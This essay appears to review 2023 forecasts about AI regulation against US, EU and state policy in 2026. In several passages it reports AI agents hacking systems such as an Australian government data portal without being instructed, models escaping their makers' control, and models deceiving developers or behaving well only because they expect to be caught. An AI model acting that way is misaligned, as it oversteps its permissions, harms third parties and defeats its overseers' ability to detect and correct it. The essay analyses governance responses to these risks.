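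New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026 and lists laws on a wide range of subjects, including one in Illinois on AI in hiring. A hiring law confirms Barnett's view that legislators like to regulate AI, but it does nothing to stop a model from evading human control.

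There is still no comprehensive federal law on AI. Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, mainly to strengthen cybersecurity and work with companies on advanced AI. Later that month, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the administration's proposal to vet models had left some people in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation. In July, the administration began deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews. The administration had already asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

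In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Under Biden's order, by contrast, companies could read exactly what they had to report, but officials had no clear power to stop a release. The Trump administration appears to have more influence over releases and has given the public far fewer ways to check how it uses that influence.

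Trump's main public agreement with the industry is also voluntary. On September 29, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, in which the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on December 3, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to have had a board committee meet to review compliance.

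This goes somewhat further than the promises companies made to Biden in July 2023. Soares had complained before Bletchley that nobody was asking for independent assessments of the danger each company was creating. An outside auditor could provide one, but the companies will choose and pay their auditors, and the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the accord.

The United States and China have also started to discuss AI risk directly. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says this could help because, if one country's AI agent broke into the other's sensitive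 infrastructure, its government would currently have no clear way to show that it had not ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, said that much would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the American treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons two years earlier. Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and in the same week Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments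 have so far gone beyond Bletchley by agreeing to talk regularly, but neither has agreed to limit its own AI development, which was the subject of Grace's question about mutual restraint.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have written much stronger proposals than any they considered in 2023. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

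The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which is close to what Altman and Marcus each asked the Senate for in 2023. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would let regulators limit how quickly capabilities grow and require human oversight of research, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

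Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter predicted that AI companies would help shape the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic is trying to do so, although its draft would give the government powers it does not have now.

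Passing any of these bills will be difficult. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted in favor. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December.

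Both parties have shown some interest, however. More than two dozen members of the House have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for ideas including mandatory off switches and a ban on superintelligence. In 2013, Yudkowsky expected nobody in power to consider the policy that people like him wanted. That part of his forecast is now wrong, even if the policy never becomes law.

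### How does Barnett's forecast stand?

Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. No current measure clearly meets his description.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Relevance to deception by models | Does it fit the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 | Requires tests and work to reduce risks, which can include loss of control | Similar in content, but not American |
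| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this seriously raises catastrophic risk | Partly; it is a state law and prescribes no test |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Partly at most |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Unknown to the public | No, since it is not a requirement |
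| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies promise to monitor the alignment of their models | No, since it has no legal force |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing against safety standards | Probably, if it passes and the standards cover deception |

SB 53 comes closest among the American laws in force. It treats a model's deception of its own developer as a safety incident, an idea that hardly anyone outside alignment research discussed before 2023. But developers have to report the deception only once someone notices it, and the law does not require any of the methods Barnett listed for finding it.

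Forecasters on Manifold gave Barnett's question 82%, which is inside his range, but the time that has passed without such a rule is slight evidence against his forecast. Someone who gave a 75% chance in November 2023, the midpoint of his range, and thought the rule had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, should have lowered their estimate to about 63% by December 2026. Barnett's own estimate should have fallen by less, because he expected rules to follow capabilities and so never thought the chance was the same every year. The bills of late 2026 could also justify raising it again.

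His more general forecast, that rules would become stricter and broader as AI improved, has held up over the whole period, though it looked wrong in the middle. By the autumn of 2025, an order had been revoked, an institute had been renamed, and a summit had been mostly about investment. A year later, Europe was enforcing its rules, states had passed laws, and there were serious federal bills. He had said that he was forecasting a direction, and that direction now looks roughly right. He had also expected rules similar to those mainstream safety researchers would write, but governments outside Europe have not adopted many of those.

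### The 40% forecast about the executive order

A LessWrong commenter made one of the few 2023 forecasts whose deadline has passed, giving about a 40% chance that respected safety researchers from different camps would clearly call Biden's order largely unhelpful by late 2025. The commenter argued that governments wanted AI for military uses and influencing opinion, so they would pursue it whatever they told safety researchers. The commenter also argued that officials were used to writing policies that please an interest group without achieving much, and that the money in AI would push them in the same direction.

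The forecast was probably wrong. By late 2025, the field had reached no clear verdict of this kind. The order had been out of force for most of that year, so disappointed researchers could blame its revocation as easily as its contents, which made the original question harder to judge.

A forecaster who says 40% will not score very badly whether or not the event happens. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the event did not happen, the commenter scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50%. An optimist who had said 10% would have scored 0.01. If the event had happened, the commenter would have scored 0.36.

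Some of the commenter's specific worries were more accurate than the overall forecast. The commenter worried that safety researchers would end up in government jobs with little influence. The American center's small budget and lack of a permanent director somewhat fit that description, though a different administration was mostly responsible. The commenter also worried that the order would not lead to better policy, but California's use of the same compute threshold is evidence against that.

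### Has regulation bought any time?

Kokotajlo was right in 2023 to think the world was on its way to ruling out a future in which the government believes companies that insist AGI is safe. Amodei has given a one in four chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and other heads of AI companies have also warned of grim consequences. In 2025 and 2026, the companies often talked about danger while the president rejected binding rules. But none of Kokotajlo's three cases quite covers a government that hears the warning from the developers and still prefers to let them decide.

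He thought governments were more likely to pass rules that neither fixed the problem nor significantly delayed dangerous AI. Of the three, this is the closest so far to what has happened. The state laws require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and the White House accord adds auditors. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but a company can still train that model and use it elsewhere. When American officials decide who can have a new model, they may delay public use, but the model already exists by then.

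The SAFE AI Act is an attempt at Kokotajlo's third case, in which good regulation holds back dangerous AI long enough for more work on alignment. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after the law passed. Even if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, those measures would not apply until around the end of 2028. If training computation kept doubling every six months, as Epoch estimated in 2023, developers would by then be using eight times as much as when the law passed.

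International coordination looks even further away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In 2023, one person who wanted a complete halt had become slightly more hopeful that governments would eventually agree to one. The bills and the US-China talks give that person a little more reason for hope, but nobody has yet given up a large training run because of a treaty or law.

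### Did the incidents of 2026 act as warning shots?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident of its own by September. These incidents were smaller than what most people meant by "warning shots". According to Baker Botts, the incidents leading laboratories had reported by November had not caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But nobody had told the agents to attack those systems, so the incidents were much closer to loss of control than a crime committed with a chatbot would be.

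Governments did act afterwards. Trump negotiated the accord in September, following reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents was also reached that month. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) covered the creation of a new federal task force on October 4. Later that week, the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The bills in Congress became considerably stronger during the autumn.

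It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. Before most of them became public, Trump had issued his June order on advanced AI, and officials had begun to restrict access to models unusually good at finding security flaws. The Associated Press report connects Trump's policy changes in the autumn with the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who had warned about the dangers of AI. An election was also approaching, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The incidents may have mattered most because they made an existing worry easier to explain.

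Hobbhahn had imagined people forgetting AI incidents as quickly as oil spills, which Schubert had found implausible. Schubert was closer to the truth, at least for the first few months, since the incidents were still a reason for hearings, bills and diplomatic talks in December. A year without dramatic incidents would be a fairer test of Hobbhahn's forecast.

Soares's main evidence that a warning shot would change little was the failure to ban gain-of-function research after Covid-19. That evidence is now weaker. In May 2025, Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and paused the rest until officials had written a new policy. This is not a general ban, and it came more than five years after the pandemic began. It suggests that governments can act on a disaster after a long delay, which should not much reassure someone who expects dangerous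 AI within a few years.

The measures taken in 2026 also fit Carlsmith's warning that people might respond to an early failure by repairing only the symptom. According to CNA, the companies in the accord will monitor their models' alignment in critical areas so that the models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways. This addresses the behavior everybody had just seen, but it would not necessarily reveal a model that behaved well because it expected to be caught if it didn't. The Justice Department's new task force mostly has other aims. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its purpose is to coordinate enforcement, prevent misuse of AI and support innovation.

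Testing methods have not kept up either. By one account, officials at Bletchley hardly discussed agents, and three years later there was still no standard way to test whether an agent behaves safely. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where the usual test checks only whether the booking is correct and misses a serious mistake made in the process. In this case, the 2023 worry that rules would come late for each new kind of danger has held up well.

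But the SAFE AI Act would also address a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Its limits on automated research are meant for AI systems that improve their successors with little human involvement. Several people in 2023 expected regulators to fall behind in that situation. If Congress passed the limits before such systems existed, it would be strong evidence that governments can plan for a danger they have not seen.

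### What do the people who made the forecasts say now?

There is no well-known case of someone who lowered their p(doom) because of the 2023 response and publicly raised it again when the response weakened. This is only weak evidence for the original updates, because most of the people concerned never gave a figure, and anyone who changed their mind may not have said so publicly.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That June he still put his p(doom) at 70%, the lower figure from his 2023 discussion, though this was before the executive order was revoked. In April 2025, he and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, American officials learn that their most advanced AI may be misaligned but keep developing it for fear of losing to China, and it later kills almost everyone. This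 is close to the bad future he had considered most likely in 2023, so his hope for coordination had not made him confident that it would happen.

Barnett has moved away from safety campaigning. In 2025 he helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. That is consistent with his 2023 belief that society would handle the main dangers without heroic efforts from worried researchers, but it isn't evidence that he was right. Nor does founding the company amount to retracting his forecast about deception rules, which has eight years left.

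Manheim and Wildeford expressed surprise in 2023 but gave no risk estimates, so a later estimate from either could not show that they had reversed an update. Both have continued to work on AI risk and policy.

In January 2024 MIRI called the outlook a little less bleak, but in a status report that December it wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. The two statements are consistent, because MIRI had never thought the 2023 measures would prevent a catastrophe. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, mainly on its new communication and governance teams. The American government's testing center has a budget only about one and a half times as large.

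MIRI's leaders now spend much of their time trying to persuade the public. Barnett had advised against this, and they had long considered it a distraction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and that Soares spoke the next month at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, attended by between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article argues that years of private work with experts and officials have failed and safety campaigners need to ally with people who worry about jobs, children and data centers.

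The commentator Anton Leicht, quoted in the same article, disagrees. He fears that a popular movement would forget about extinction, and polls give him some support. In one 2025 survey, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centers in November 2026, but a data center ban does not make an AI model safer. This also supports part of Yudkowsky's 2013 forecast that ordinary people would react to AI by worrying about more familiar problems. But the legislators who wrote the SAFE AI Act in the same political atmosphere made limits on self-improving AI a central part of it.

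Every year, LessWrong members review the previous year's posts and vote on which have held up. Barnett's essay became eligible at the end of 2024, just before Trump took office, when Biden's order was still in force and the deadline for the forecast about deception was ten years away. That was too early for a vote to settle whether governments would stay attentive, and the site does not review the same year's posts again.
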